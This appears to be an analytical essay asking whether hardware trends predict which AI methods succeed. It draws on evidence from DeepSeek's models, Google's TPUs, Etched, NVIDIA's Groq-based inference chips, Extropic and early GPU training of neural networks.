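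Chipmakers have also started to spend much more on memory. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit next to the processor, rose from about half of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. The one-way speed of those links doubled from 450 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 900 on the GB200, based on figures in DeepSeek's hardware paper.

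So the balance inside a chip is partly a choice, and forecasters shouldn't simply extrapolate the old trends. But the faster memory is expensive. Ma and Patterson found that high-bandwidth memory cost 1.35 times as much per unit of bandwidth in 2025 as in 2023. The equivalent cost of ordinary memory fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025, although all memory prices rose sharply in 2026.

On-chip memory has hit a more physical limit. Processors keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory made from the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic units. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a blog post reviewing a 2021 forecast, notes that the SRAM cell in N3E, one of the chipmaker TSMC's 3-nanometre processes, is the same size as in its older 5-nanometre process. Chipmakers promise a gain of just under 20% from their next processes. Logic is still shrinking, so a new chip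 can fit more multipliers into the same area but hardly any more memory to supply them with data.

Groq and Cerebras ran into a problem when they went against this trend and relied on very large amounts of SRAM. Their chips move data extremely fast, about 80 terabytes per second for Groq's, but language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory.

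### What the trends favour

If arithmetic takes little time and energy compared with moving data, good methods should move fewer bytes for each token they process. The easiest way to do this is to store numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data moved, and it also makes the multipliers smaller, so more of them fit on a chip. Shazeer said that chip designers and model designers had to plan this together. Model designers see low precision as a risk and an annoyance, so if chip designers simply ask them what to build, they will say they don't want it.

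Recent models fit this prediction well. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) write in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that no large open model had used 8-bit arithmetic in training before DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In their tests, 8-bit arithmetic reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a successor that stores most of its weights in 4 bits, a format the company adopted before chips could take full advantage of it. Current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit one no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, so for now the format only saves memory. DeepSeek expects future chips to be able to do this multiplication about a third more efficiently.

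A second large source of traffic is the key-value cache. When a transformer writes text, it stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. It reads them all again for each new token. The work is mostly multiplying matrices by single vectors, the worst case in the roofline calculation. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the vectors from all of a layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) into one shorter vector. According to Zhao and colleagues, its cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. With 100,000 tokens of context, the caches would be about 7 and 52 gigabytes. For each new token, a Rubin GPU would need about 0.4 milliseconds to read DeepSeek-V3's cache and 2.7 to read Llama's.

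Sparse attention goes further by reading only part of the cache. DeepSeek-V4 alternates between two layer designs, which AMD describes in detail for the smaller Flash version. The first merges every 4 tokens into one entry, scores all the merged entries with a lightweight calculation, and reads the 512 highest-scoring ones along with the latest 128 tokens. The second merges 128 tokens at a time and reads everything. With a million tokens of context, the first design reads 640 entries and the second about 7,900, while ordinary attention would read a million. DeepSeek says that at that length, the larger Pro version needs 27% of the FLOPs per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs.

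MiniMax M3, another 2026 model, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers, according to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck*, a report on speeding up the model on AMD chips. But choosing which entries to read also takes time. When vLLM's engineers let neighbouring layers share one choice, the time per token fell by about 10% for a single user and 4% under heavy load. AMD adds that collecting scattered entries takes two extra passes over data that ordinary attention does not use.

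Sparse attention is also weaker evidence for the hardware view than the compressed cache is. DeepSeek says it uses sparse attention because the computation required by ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. Designers who wanted million-token contexts would have had to deal with that growth on almost any chip.

Mixtures of experts, which use only a few blocks of weights (the "experts") for each token, fit the hardware trends less well. The share of parameters that DeepSeek's models use for each token fell from 9% in V2 (21 billion of 236 billion) to 5.5% in V3 (37 billion of 671 billion) and 3% in V4-Pro (49 billion of 1.6 trillion). Training V3 takes about 250 billion FLOPs per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama-3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token.

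Mixtures of experts save arithmetic, which is plentiful, but use more memory and more communication between chips, which are scarcer. Ma and Patterson therefore say that they help training but make the model harder to serve. The effect depends heavily on how many tokens the chip processes together. With one user, the chip reads only the chosen experts, so it moves far less data than it would for a dense model of the same total size. With a few hundred tokens, it reads nearly all the experts but uses each one for only a few tokens. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes one token in 32. To give each expert the roughly 300 tokens needed to keep an H100 busy, an operator would have to process about 9,500 tokens at once.

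Mixtures of experts succeeded because they get more quality out of each FLOP and because large operators can gather enough users to fill each expert's batches. A forecaster who looked only at the growing gap between arithmetic speed and bandwidth might have predicted that they would fail. They also look a little like what Dean described for a world of cheap memory, since the model selects the weights it uses from a very large store.

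Hardware trends also favour text diffusion, which hasn't taken over. Ma and Patterson review six recent developments in language models and find that only diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, which they call relatively easy to supply. On hardware grounds alone, diffusion should be gaining on models that generate one token at a time. DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax M3 still generate text that way, but their engineers reduce the disadvantage by using a small module to predict tokens ahead, so that the full model can check several together. In DeepSeek-V3, the prediction for the second token is right 80–90% of the time, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. This small change to the established method thus provides part of the advantage that diffusion would have offered.

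### DeepSeek's restricted chips

DeepSeek's training of V3 is close to a natural experiment. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with American export rules. The H800 moves data between neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, counting both directions. The American government imposed this limit for foreign policy reasons unrelated to what DeepSeek's models needed.

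Zhao and colleagues report that, because of the limit, DeepSeek trained the model without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each matrix across several chips and needs fast links between them. DeepSeek also changed how the model chooses experts. The 256 experts sat on eight servers of eight GPUs each, and data moved about four times as fast within a server as between servers. If a token's eight experts were all on different servers, the token would have to cross the slow network eight times. DeepSeek therefore put 32 experts on each server and allowed each token to use experts on at most four servers, so that a token crosses the network at most four times. The GPUs inside each server then pass it on over their faster links.

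This rule is part of the model itself. The router, which picks experts, may have to skip a high-scoring expert because it is on a fifth server. Few published design choices have such a clear cause in hardware.

DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4 and says it redesigned how it spreads work across chips to keep training efficient without it. It also wrote a kernel that divides the experts into small groups and moves the data for one group while the chip computes another. Processing one token in one expert takes 6hd FLOPs and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's vector and d is the expert's inner width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 FLOPs per byte for V4-Pro. If a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its link speed is below that ratio, all the transfers can happen while the chip computes. A chip doing 2,000 trillion FLOPs per second would need links of about 326 gigabytes per second, and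 DeepSeek advises chipmakers that much faster links would bring little benefit. It tested the scheme on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times on general workloads.

The choice that came from one particular restriction lasted a single major generation, while low precision, compressed caches and mixtures of experts all carried over into V4. This roughly fits the view that long trends determine the general direction and individual chips the details. But the case has no proper control group, and the general direction probably didn't depend on the restriction. Shazeer had helped to invent modern mixtures of experts at Google, which designs its own chips and faced no such limit. DeepSeek also kept the transformer throughout, so the case shows hardware changing a design within a family of methods, not the choice of family.

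A smaller example in the same paper is closer to what Hooker describes. DeepSeek's researchers invented a number format that spaces its values logarithmically. In tests on models with about 7 billion parameters, the 8-bit version gave better training accuracy than the two standard 8-bit formats. But the GPUs were slow at the logarithms and exponentials needed to convert it, which could add 50–100% overhead to sending the data, and DeepSeek didn't adopt the format. A better idea clearly lost because of the chip, although it was only one component and its inventors published a request for hardware that would support it.

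### Calculating a design from a chip

If hardware determines the details of a model, designers should be able to calculate them from a chip's specifications. Sun and colleagues tried this with models for robots and vehicles. They combined a roofline estimate of each model's speed with a formula that predicts its error from its depth, width, number of experts and similar choices. On models not used to fit it, the formula explained about 95% of the variation in error. The speed estimate takes so little compute that they could evaluate more than 50,000 designs in about 20 minutes.

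All the best designs were mixtures of experts. The mathematical reason is fairly simple for a device with one user. If a model uses K of its E experts for each token, raising E adds weights to store but doesn't add arithmetic or reading for that token. When speed is the only limit, the best K/E is therefore as small as possible. When memory is also limited, the best ratio is higher because the extra experts take up memory.

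The best designs were also wide and shallow, generally with fewer than 20 layers. Few experts worked best for reading a long prompt, because with many experts, each one's weights had to be loaded for only a handful of tokens. For writing text, it was best to have as many experts as possible, and for a balanced workload, around eight. Sun and colleagues concluded that no design is best everywhere and that a design which is optimal on one chip is not optimal on another.

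This is good evidence that a forecaster with a chip's specifications can predict a lot about which models will suit it. Chipmakers usually publish or leak those specifications well before the chips are common. However, the researchers trained each model on only 10 billion tokens, far fewer than the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the best designs had the largest width or the most experts that the search allowed, so the optimum may lie outside the range searched. The search also included only transformers.

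### Predicting properties but not methods

Hardware trends are most useful for ruling methods out. Gholami and colleagues give the example of graph neural networks, which work on data such as social networks or molecules. These are often limited by bandwidth rather than arithmetic, so they make poor use of current accelerators. A forecaster could reasonably have predicted that they would be harder to scale up than methods built from large matrix multiplications. Ruling out methods this way still leaves many others, and hardware trends alone don't rank them.

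The prediction can also change when a new kind of memory arrives. Ma and Patterson discuss high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the type of memory used in solid-state drives. They give the capacity of one stack as 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for a stack of current high-bandwidth memory, with the same bandwidth. It takes far longer to begin each read, and it wears out if a program writes to it too often, so it would suit the weights of a finished model but not its constantly changing cache. If it becomes common, mixtures of experts should become much larger, which would move AI somewhat closer to Dean's very large memories. This forecast is useful, but it depends on which memory technology succeeds. The reviewer of the 2021 forecast admits being too optimistic about new kinds of memory, most of which have since drawn little attention.

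Even when a hardware trend is clear, the problem it creates usually has several solutions. One example is the bandwidth needed to read the key-value cache. Zhao and colleagues list sharing keys and values between attention heads, keeping only recent tokens, storing the cache in fewer bits, compressing it as DeepSeek does, reading only selected parts, and using methods such as Mamba-2, whose stored state doesn't grow with the length of the text. Methods like Mamba-2 could replace the transformer, while the others keep it. Someone who knew in 2016 what the bandwidth figures for 2026 would be could have predicted that designers would try to reduce the data read for each token, but not whether models would still use attention.

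## The view that good methods come first and hardware follows

Shazeer said that algorithms follow the hardware, and Dean answered that the hardware had to change first. In Patel's interview, Dean described Google's TPUs as "really just reduced-precision linear algebra machines". He added that once researchers have such a machine, they want to exploit it.

On this view, chipmakers mostly build for methods that already work, so the close fit between method and chip comes afterwards. Hardware trends therefore partly reflect what the field believed a few years earlier. A forecaster who treats them as evidence independent of the field's opinion may be counting that opinion twice.

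### The first TPU

Google's engineers began discussing GPUs and custom chips for their data centres in 2006. They built nothing for seven years, because the few programs that could use special hardware ran on spare capacity at almost no extra cost. In 2013 they projected that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search, with its new neural networks, for three minutes a day. Jouppi, Young and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) that the company then designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months.

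The networks came before the chip. Dean (2019) reports in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* that Google already had much more accurate speech and image models by mid-2012. It had trained them with DistBelief, a system that spread the work over many ordinary computers.

Google's measurements also support Dean's remark about GPUs, at least for running finished networks. Users were waiting for answers, so Google could not process requests in large batches. Under that limit, NVIDIA's K80 GPU was only a little faster than an Intel CPU, while the TPU was on average 15–30 times as fast as either. Google was testing its own chip, and it ran the K80 with its speed boost turned off, but that would not explain such a large gap. Google bought ordinary GPUs for training, so they can't have been such a bad fit for that work.

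Jouppi and colleagues list the networks the TPUs were running in July 2016. The last column of the table applies the roofline formula to their figures. The chip needed about 1,350 operations per byte of weights to reach full speed, counting a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation.

| Type of network | Share of deployed TPUs | Operations per byte of weights | Ceiling, as a share of peak speed |
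|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61% | 168–200 | 12–15% |
| LSTM | 29% | 64–96 | 5–7% |
| Convolutional | 5% | 1,750–2,888 | 100% |

Google built the TPU for networks it was already running, but only the convolutional ones, which made up a twentieth of the work, could come near its peak speed. The main problem was slow memory, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's memory would have tripled the speed the TPU achieved. Someone guessing Google's priorities from the chip alone might well have concluded that the company cared mostly about image recognition.

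The mix contains no transformers, because Vaswani and colleagues did not publish the design until 2017. They trained it on P100s, which Peake describes as the first GPU that NVIDIA designed explicitly for deep learning. NVIDIA released the P100 in 2016, so its engineers had earlier networks in mind, but the transformer could run well on it from the start. Chips built for one generation of networks probably helped to select the next, although the dates show only that this was possible.

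### Tensor cores and low precision

NVIDIA's chips followed the methods by four to five years. Deep networks won the main image recognition contest in 2012. The P100 came out in 2016, followed in 2017 by the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices in a single operation. The transformer also dates from 2017, and NVIDIA's first circuits named after it, the Transformer Engine, appeared in the H100 in 2022. They switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic to save time without losing much accuracy.

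NVIDIA's tensor cores can't have been a response to the transformer, because the company must have begun designing them well before 2017. Despite its name, the Transformer Engine mainly speeds up low-precision matrix multiplication, which rival architectures such as Mamba also use. Peake notes that NVIDIA adds circuits with each generation but keeps the programming model, so the same chip can still draw graphics or simulate physics. NVIDIA's response to the transformer therefore made transformers faster while leaving its chips able to run the alternatives.

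It is harder to say whether methods or chips led the move to low precision. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, for example, began as a software shortcut in DistBelief, which cut 32-bit numbers to 16 bits to reduce network traffic. Jouppi (2024), in *The Big, the Small, and the Not Right at All*, recalls that the TPU team realised it could feed these shortened numbers straight into the multipliers and get the same results as the existing software.

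Bfloat16 also made the multipliers much smaller. Dean explains that a multiplier needs about (M + 1)² adders, where M is the number of bits that store a number's digits. That comes to 576 adders for ordinary 32-bit numbers (M = 23), 121 for the standard 16-bit format (M = 10), and 64 for bfloat16 (M = 7). Bfloat16 gives up precision to keep the range of a 32-bit number, which suits neural networks because they tolerate rounding better than they tolerate numbers going out of range. By December 2018 Intel had announced that it would support bfloat16 too.

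The 8-bit arithmetic in the first TPU was a riskier choice. Dean told Patel that the team had some early evidence that 8 bits would be enough to run a trained model, and that they built the whole chip around 8-bit arithmetic even though they weren't sure. The potential saving was large, since multiplying 8-bit integers can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

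Hardware also shapes methods. In February 2026 Dean told the podcast Latent Space that Google adapts its models to the chips it will have. Its researchers may even train a model at a lower precision than current chips fully support because a later generation will support it. Low precision is useful only because small multipliers use little chip area and energy and because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic.

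### How far ahead chip plans look

Hooker's rule that a chip is worth building only if it stays in use for about three years comes from Dean's 2019 paper. Dean also writes that a design takes 18–24 months to reach a data centre, so designers have to predict what researchers will want to run two to five years after design begins. Later accounts from Google give similar or longer periods.

| Account | Start of design to data centre | Time in service | How far ahead designers must look |
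|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, 2019 | 18–24 months | at least 3 years | 2–5 years |
| Jouppi, 2024 | at least 2 years | at least 6 years | 2–8 years |
| Dean, interviewed by Patel, 2025 | about 22 months, plus installation | not given | 2–2.5 years for the first use |
| Dean, interviewed by Latent Space, 2026 | about 2 years | 3–5 years | 2–6 years |

A chip whose design begins in December 2026 would thus arrive around the end of 2028 and have to stay useful until at least the end of 2031. Dean says large changes usually have to wait for the TPU two generations after the current one. So engineers have already started on nearly every accelerator that will be running at the end of 2028, and anyone who knew their plans would know roughly which operations those chips will run efficiently.

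After that the plans are much less useful for forecasting, even though the chips last for years. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the rate Epoch AI found for 2026, today's chips would supply about 15% of capacity at the end of 2028 and 6% a year later. About 38% of the capacity at the end of 2029 would already have been running a year earlier. The rest could come from designs nobody has begun yet, although companies will probably keep buying some older ones.

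Outsiders see only part of these plans. SemiAnalysis reports that NVIDIA has announced systems for its Feynman generation but has only hinted at the architecture. Peake lists the earlier Rubin Ultra for 2027, with a terabyte of fast memory per package and 100,000 trillion 4-bit FLOPs per second. A terabyte can hold 2 trillion 4-bit weights, more than the 1.6 trillion in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This suggests that very large mixture-of-experts models will become easier to serve, whether or not they use attention.

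A planned feature may also be weak evidence that its designers expect a method to succeed. Dean told Latent Space that Google sometimes adds a speculative feature if it takes up very little of the chip and could make something ten times as fast. A feature might take up 1% of the chip's area and raise performance by 50% if the method it supports catches on. Adding it would then be worthwhile even if the method had only about a 2% chance of catching on. A circuit that takes up a third of the chip is a much more serious commitment.

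### Etched's bet on the transformer

In 2024 the start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip with the transformer built into its circuits. It could not run convolutional networks or LSTMs. Etched admitted that if another architecture replaced the transformer, "our chips will be useless". Invoking the hardware lottery, the company argued that the models that run fastest and cheapest win, so chips like Sohu would help keep transformers dominant.

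Etched argued that most of a GPU's transistors go toward making it programmable. An H100 has 528 tensor cores with 512 multiply-add circuits each. At about 10,000 transistors per circuit, these circuits use 2.7 billion of the chip's 80 billion transistors, or 3.3%. Etched claimed that one server with eight Sohus would replace 160 H100s, or 20 per Sohu. It also claimed 90% utilisation, compared with about 30% on a GPU. The higher utilisation would account for a factor of three, so each Sohu would also have needed nearly seven times an H100's peak speed. Etched published these figures about two years before it delivered a system.

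Etched put the cost of a chip project at $50–100 million. If a company spends $10 billion on running a model, a 1% saving is worth $100 million, which could pay for a chip designed for that model.

However, the system Etched eventually sold could run more than transformers. *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company changed course to support a variety of architectures. *Etched* (Hamid, 2026), written for one of the company's investors, says the original bet on transformers expanded to inference (running finished models) more broadly. *Partnering with Etched*, by Sequoia Capital, another investor, says the system also runs Mamba. The first customer, the trading firm Jane Street, installed a rack in July 2026 and then led the funding round that valued Etched at $21 billion.

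One likely reason for the change is that the transformer kept changing. Etched's 2024 calculation used a dense model with 70 billion parameters and a batch of 2,175 tokens, so the chip would use each weight 2,175 times every time it was loaded. In DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model released later that year, each expert would process only about 68 tokens from the same batch on average. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) instead advertises systems designed for mixtures of experts with trillions of parameters. It claims that these systems sustain more than 80% of peak speed because their arithmetic circuits run at under half the usual voltage and so produce less heat.

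Google had faced the same choice when designing the first TPU. Jouppi said it was better to give up the last 10–20% of possible optimisation than to build a chip that might be obsolete in a year. Etched's change of course is only one case, but it fits that advice. The company still sells a specialised product to people who use transformers, but it no longer depends on transformers remaining in use.

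### NVIDIA's inference chips

NVIDIA's deal with Groq is a clearer case of demand changing a chip plan. NVIDIA had planned for its Rubin line to include the CPX, a chip for processing long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. StorageReview reports that by NVIDIA's conference in March 2026, a rack of Groq chips for generating answers had replaced the planned CPX rack. NVIDIA had therefore switched from a chip for compute-bound work to chips for memory-bound work.

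NVIDIA says the new rack is meant to meet the demands of AI agents, which reason, call tools and wait for their own output before continuing. Models that write out long chains of reasoning had already made generating output a much more important stage.

NVIDIA could change its plan quickly because it bought access to an existing design. On 24 December 2025 Groq announced a non-exclusive licence and said that its founder, Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's first TPU, would join NVIDIA. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* puts the deal at $20 billion. The first chip appeared three months later, and Techzine assumes that Groq had done most of the development before the deal. A forecaster who followed only NVIDIA's published plans would have missed the change, even though chips took no less time to design than before.

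The new chip, the Groq 3 LPU, has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory, and NVIDIA puts its bandwidth at 150 terabytes per second, according to Noqta. That is seven or eight times a Rubin GPU's bandwidth. The 8,192×8,192 matrix that takes a Rubin 7 microseconds to load would take the LPU about 0.9 microseconds. But a rack of 256 LPUs holds only 128 gigabytes, so storing DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights at 4 bits each would take seven racks.

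NVIDIA therefore divides each layer between two kinds of chip. *Nvidia Inference* (2026) explains that serving more users at once barely improves a GPU's utilisation during attention, because the chip has to read a separate cache for each user. Large batches help the feed-forward part much more, because it applies the same weights to every token. The GPUs keep the caches in their large memories and calculate the attention, while the LPUs hold the feed-forward weights. NVIDIA says the two chips jointly compute every layer for every token, and claims up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for the combined system.

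This arrangement closely follows the structure of the transformer, since a model without a growing cache would have less reason to split its layers this way. But a recurrent model could also use the LPU, which multiplies matrices from very fast memory. A new method could therefore make NVIDIA's way of combining its chips obsolete without making the chips themselves useless.

### Extropic's change of direction

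Extropic started from unusual hardware and has moved towards the dominant method, the transformer. Its Z1 chip uses "pbits", circuits that switch at random between 0 and 1 with probabilities that the program can adjust. Each pbit connects to only 16 others. Extropic previously worked mainly on probabilistic models and designs resembling diffusion. Its *Z1T* (September 2026) introduced transformer-like models for the chip and gave the enormous demand for running transformers as the reason.

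Extropic had to change the models a great deal to fit the Z1. It replaced ordinary attention with a more local operation and stored the weights in 4 bits. Each output depends on only four inputs, whereas each output of a normal layer with 1,024 inputs depends on all of them. An ordinary programmable chip next to the Z1 does the operations that the Z1 can't. The system averages over many random pbits to get a useful number.

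Extropic estimates that these models use less than a hundredth of the energy they would need on an H100, a GPU from 2022. A fair test would also compare the energy each system needs to reach the same quality of answer, because a very sparse model might need to be larger.

The Z1's design predates this work. Extropic first adapted the method to its hardware, and says the results will now inform its next chips. It still expects probabilistic chips to lead to new kinds of model in the long run. But although it was founded to offer an alternative, it now designs partly for the transformer because that is what customers use. The same pressure probably affects any new chip company that has to find buyers within a few years.

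### Hardware as an independent predictor

Hooker and Shazeer have a good reply to the claim that methods come first. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, so demand from AI did not cause their original fit with neural networks. NVIDIA's first GPU for general-purpose programming came out a decade before the P100. Dean wrote in a 2019 paper that GPUs' high arithmetic speed relative to CPUs let neural networks start to show interesting results on difficult problems. Dean's two statements are compatible if GPUs suited neural networks poorly compared with what engineers could build, but much better than anything else on sale.

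The reply mainly concerns the first match. Since about 2013, chipmakers have known what AI researchers want, and Dean recommends that chip designers and machine learning researchers meet to discuss what the next chips should do. Chip plans therefore partly reflect researchers' opinions.

A forecaster should give chipmakers' plans less weight if those plans rest on researchers' opinions that the forecaster has already counted. Suppose you start with even odds that transformers will be dominant in three years, and a survey of researchers moves you to 4 to 1 in favour. You then learn that chipmakers are also designing for transformers. If that were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the chipmakers only asked the same researchers, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

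Chip plans also influence which methods become dominant. Even if NVIDIA's engineers know nothing that the researchers don't, their decisions make some operations faster, which gives methods that use those operations a better chance. That could justify odds somewhat above 4 to 1, but the effect depends on how specific the circuits are. Faster matrix multiplication helps the transformer compete with methods built on table lookups, but helps it very little against another method built on matrix multiplication.

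The most independent evidence comes from physical limits that chipmakers would face whatever researchers wanted. Jouppi says that between 2014 and 2024 the energy needed for arithmetic fell about threefold, while the energy needed to read on-chip memory hardly changed. Reusing data once it has been read is therefore likely to remain valuable under almost any method. But number formats and the balance between memory and arithmetic are largely choices. NVIDIA switched from the CPX to Groq's chips much faster than any physical trend could change.

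Chip plans may also become less useful to forecasters as engineers design chips faster. Dean told Patel that automated design could let a small team do work that now takes about 150 people 12–18 months. Manufacturing would still take three to five months, but designers would only have to look six to nine months ahead instead of two years or more. They could wait to see which methods worked before committing to a chip. Forecasters would then lose most of the two years' notice that chip plans now give.

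## How much graphics chips mattered to the rise of deep learning

GPUs were developed for video games, not AI, so the rise of deep learning is a good test of whether hardware decides which method becomes dominant. The answer depends on how much faster the chips were, which is less certain than the widely cited figures suggest, and on what else changed in the same years.

### The first experiments

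In 2004 a GPU could do little except draw, so researchers had to express their calculations as drawing operations. Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a small network to find text in images by looking at the pixels around each point. They packed the pixels for many points into one image and the network's weights into another, and the GPU multiplied the two by drawing a rectangle. On an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro, a gaming card, the network ran about 20 times as fast as on a CPU. Packing the data took 88% of the GPU's time, and the matrix multiplication took only 6%. The speedup was for running a trained network, and training one is much more demanding.

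The first results for training were far less impressive. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, trained a two-layer network on the handwritten digits in MNIST. An NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra was 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a Pentium 4. But Intel's tuned mathematics library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was then only 1.5 times as fast as the CPU. With 200 hidden units instead of 1,000, the CPU was faster. An ATI card ran 7 times as fast as the basic program, but it used 24-bit numbers, and the trained network made about twice as many errors.

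*High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) reports a similar result for convolutional networks. Rearranging each convolution into a matrix multiplication made the CPU program 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast. The GPU program was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU program, so it was only about a third faster than the improved CPU program.

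### Larger networks on programmable chips

The reported gains became much larger after 2007, when NVIDIA released CUDA, a language similar to C that let people program its GPUs without having to express their calculations as graphics operations. Researchers also moved to bigger networks, which had more calculations that the chips could do in parallel.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data one layer at a time. They compared an NVIDIA GTX 280 graphics card with a dual-core CPU running a well-tuned library. The graphics card was 13 times as fast on the smallest layer they tried and 73 times as fast on the largest. It cut the time to train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. The earlier deep belief networks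 they listed had fewer than 4 million weights.

The higher figure is partly due to the CPU slowing down more than the extra arithmetic would explain. A layer with 36.9 million weights needs about 8.8 times as much arithmetic as one with 4.2 million. The GPU took 7.5 times as long on the larger layer, but the CPU took 31 times as long. If the CPU had slowed down only in proportion to the arithmetic, the GPU would have been about 19 times as fast as the CPU on the larger layer, instead of 68. The same year, *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* (Scherer and Behnke, 2009) reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude for convolutional networks.

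In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) showed that a method most researchers had dismissed could beat the best earlier result when trained on a GPU. They trained a plain network with 12 million weights by ordinary backpropagation, slightly distorting the MNIST digits in each round so that the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, while the best earlier method, which was more complicated, misread 39. Training took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280, which ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as a CPU. Training on a CPU would have taken about 190 days.

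The researchers dismissed the CPU's vector instructions, which do the same operation on several numbers at once, because they could give at most a fourfold speedup. If the CPU program did not use these instructions, the graphics chip's advantage over tuned CPU code could have been as small as tenfold.

By January 2011 the same group had a fast program for convolutional networks. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the lowest error rates published so far on two image collections, 2.53% on NORB (photographs of toys) and 19.51% on CIFAR-10. The group used four graphics cards from NVIDIA's GTX 480 and 580 lines and said large networks now took days to train instead of months.

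The speed also let the researchers repeat experiments. Their NORB error rate is an average over 100 networks that started from different random weights. At about 2,080 seconds per pass through the data and five passes per network, that is 12 days of computing on one card. On a CPU 40 times slower, it would take about 16 months. Error rates for single networks ranged from 1.72% to 3.69%, so a group with time for only one run might have badly misjudged the design.

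The result that changed the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network in a contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the network, now known as AlexNet, which had 60 million weights. They trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories for five to six days, on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too big for one card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so they split it across both.

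In the 2012 ImageNet contest, an entry made an error when the right category was not among its five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton combined seven networks and had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A single network of theirs had an error rate of about 18%, so a group with a fraction of their computing time would still have won easily.

### Google's cluster and the three servers

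Google's cat-recognition project used CPUs rather than graphics chips. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled images from the internet (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). Training took three days on 1,000 Google machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Afterwards, some of the network's units responded selectively to faces or cats.

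Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, repeated Google's experiment at Stanford with graphics cards. They trained a network of the same size in a couple of days on three servers, each with two four-core CPUs and four GTX 680 cards, for a total of 24 CPU cores and 12 GPUs. Hooker's figure of two CPU cores and four GPUs is wrong. The Register (2013) put the cost at about $20,000, compared with $1 million for Google's machines. The lower figure probably refers to the three servers and not the full cluster of 16, whose 64 graphics cards alone would have cost more than $20,000.

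Google's project used 48,000 core-days and Stanford's used 24 GPU-days, a ratio of 2,000 CPU cores to one graphics card. Most of that gap probably came from the difficulty of keeping Google's 1,000 loosely connected machines busy, because the chips themselves differed much less in speed. The main calculations in the Stanford program ran at about 0.8 trillion FLOPs per second on each card. If both projects did about the same amount of arithmetic, Google's cores averaged around 0.4 billion FLOPs per second each. A 2.66 GHz core of the period could in principle do about 21 billion, with four multiplications and four additions per cycle. Coates and colleagues linked the Stanford servers with InfiniBand, a much faster type of network than the ordinary Ethernet in most data centres.

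Extra computing power did not guarantee a better result. In a network trained by Coates and colleagues at Stanford, the best unit for detecting faces could tell them from other images with 88.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 64.7%. The best unit for detecting cats reached 73.0%. The group then used all 16 servers to train a network six times as large, and its best units did worse, at 86.5% for faces and 69.4% for cats. They suspected that networks of this size might need new algorithms. AlexNet, which was far smaller but learned from labelled photographs, had much more influence on what researchers did next.

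### Neural network chips before 2000

If deep learning had lacked only GPUs, the special hardware of the 1980s and 1990s should have had some of the same effect. Hooker objects that many of those machines favoured logic programming, but wrongly includes the Ring Array Processor of 1989 among them. Nelson Morgan and colleagues built that machine in Berkeley for neural networks. In the title of their paper, they called it a peripheral for "connectionist applications", and connectionism was the usual name for neural network research at the time. So at least some researchers had suitable hardware, but deep learning still did not take off.

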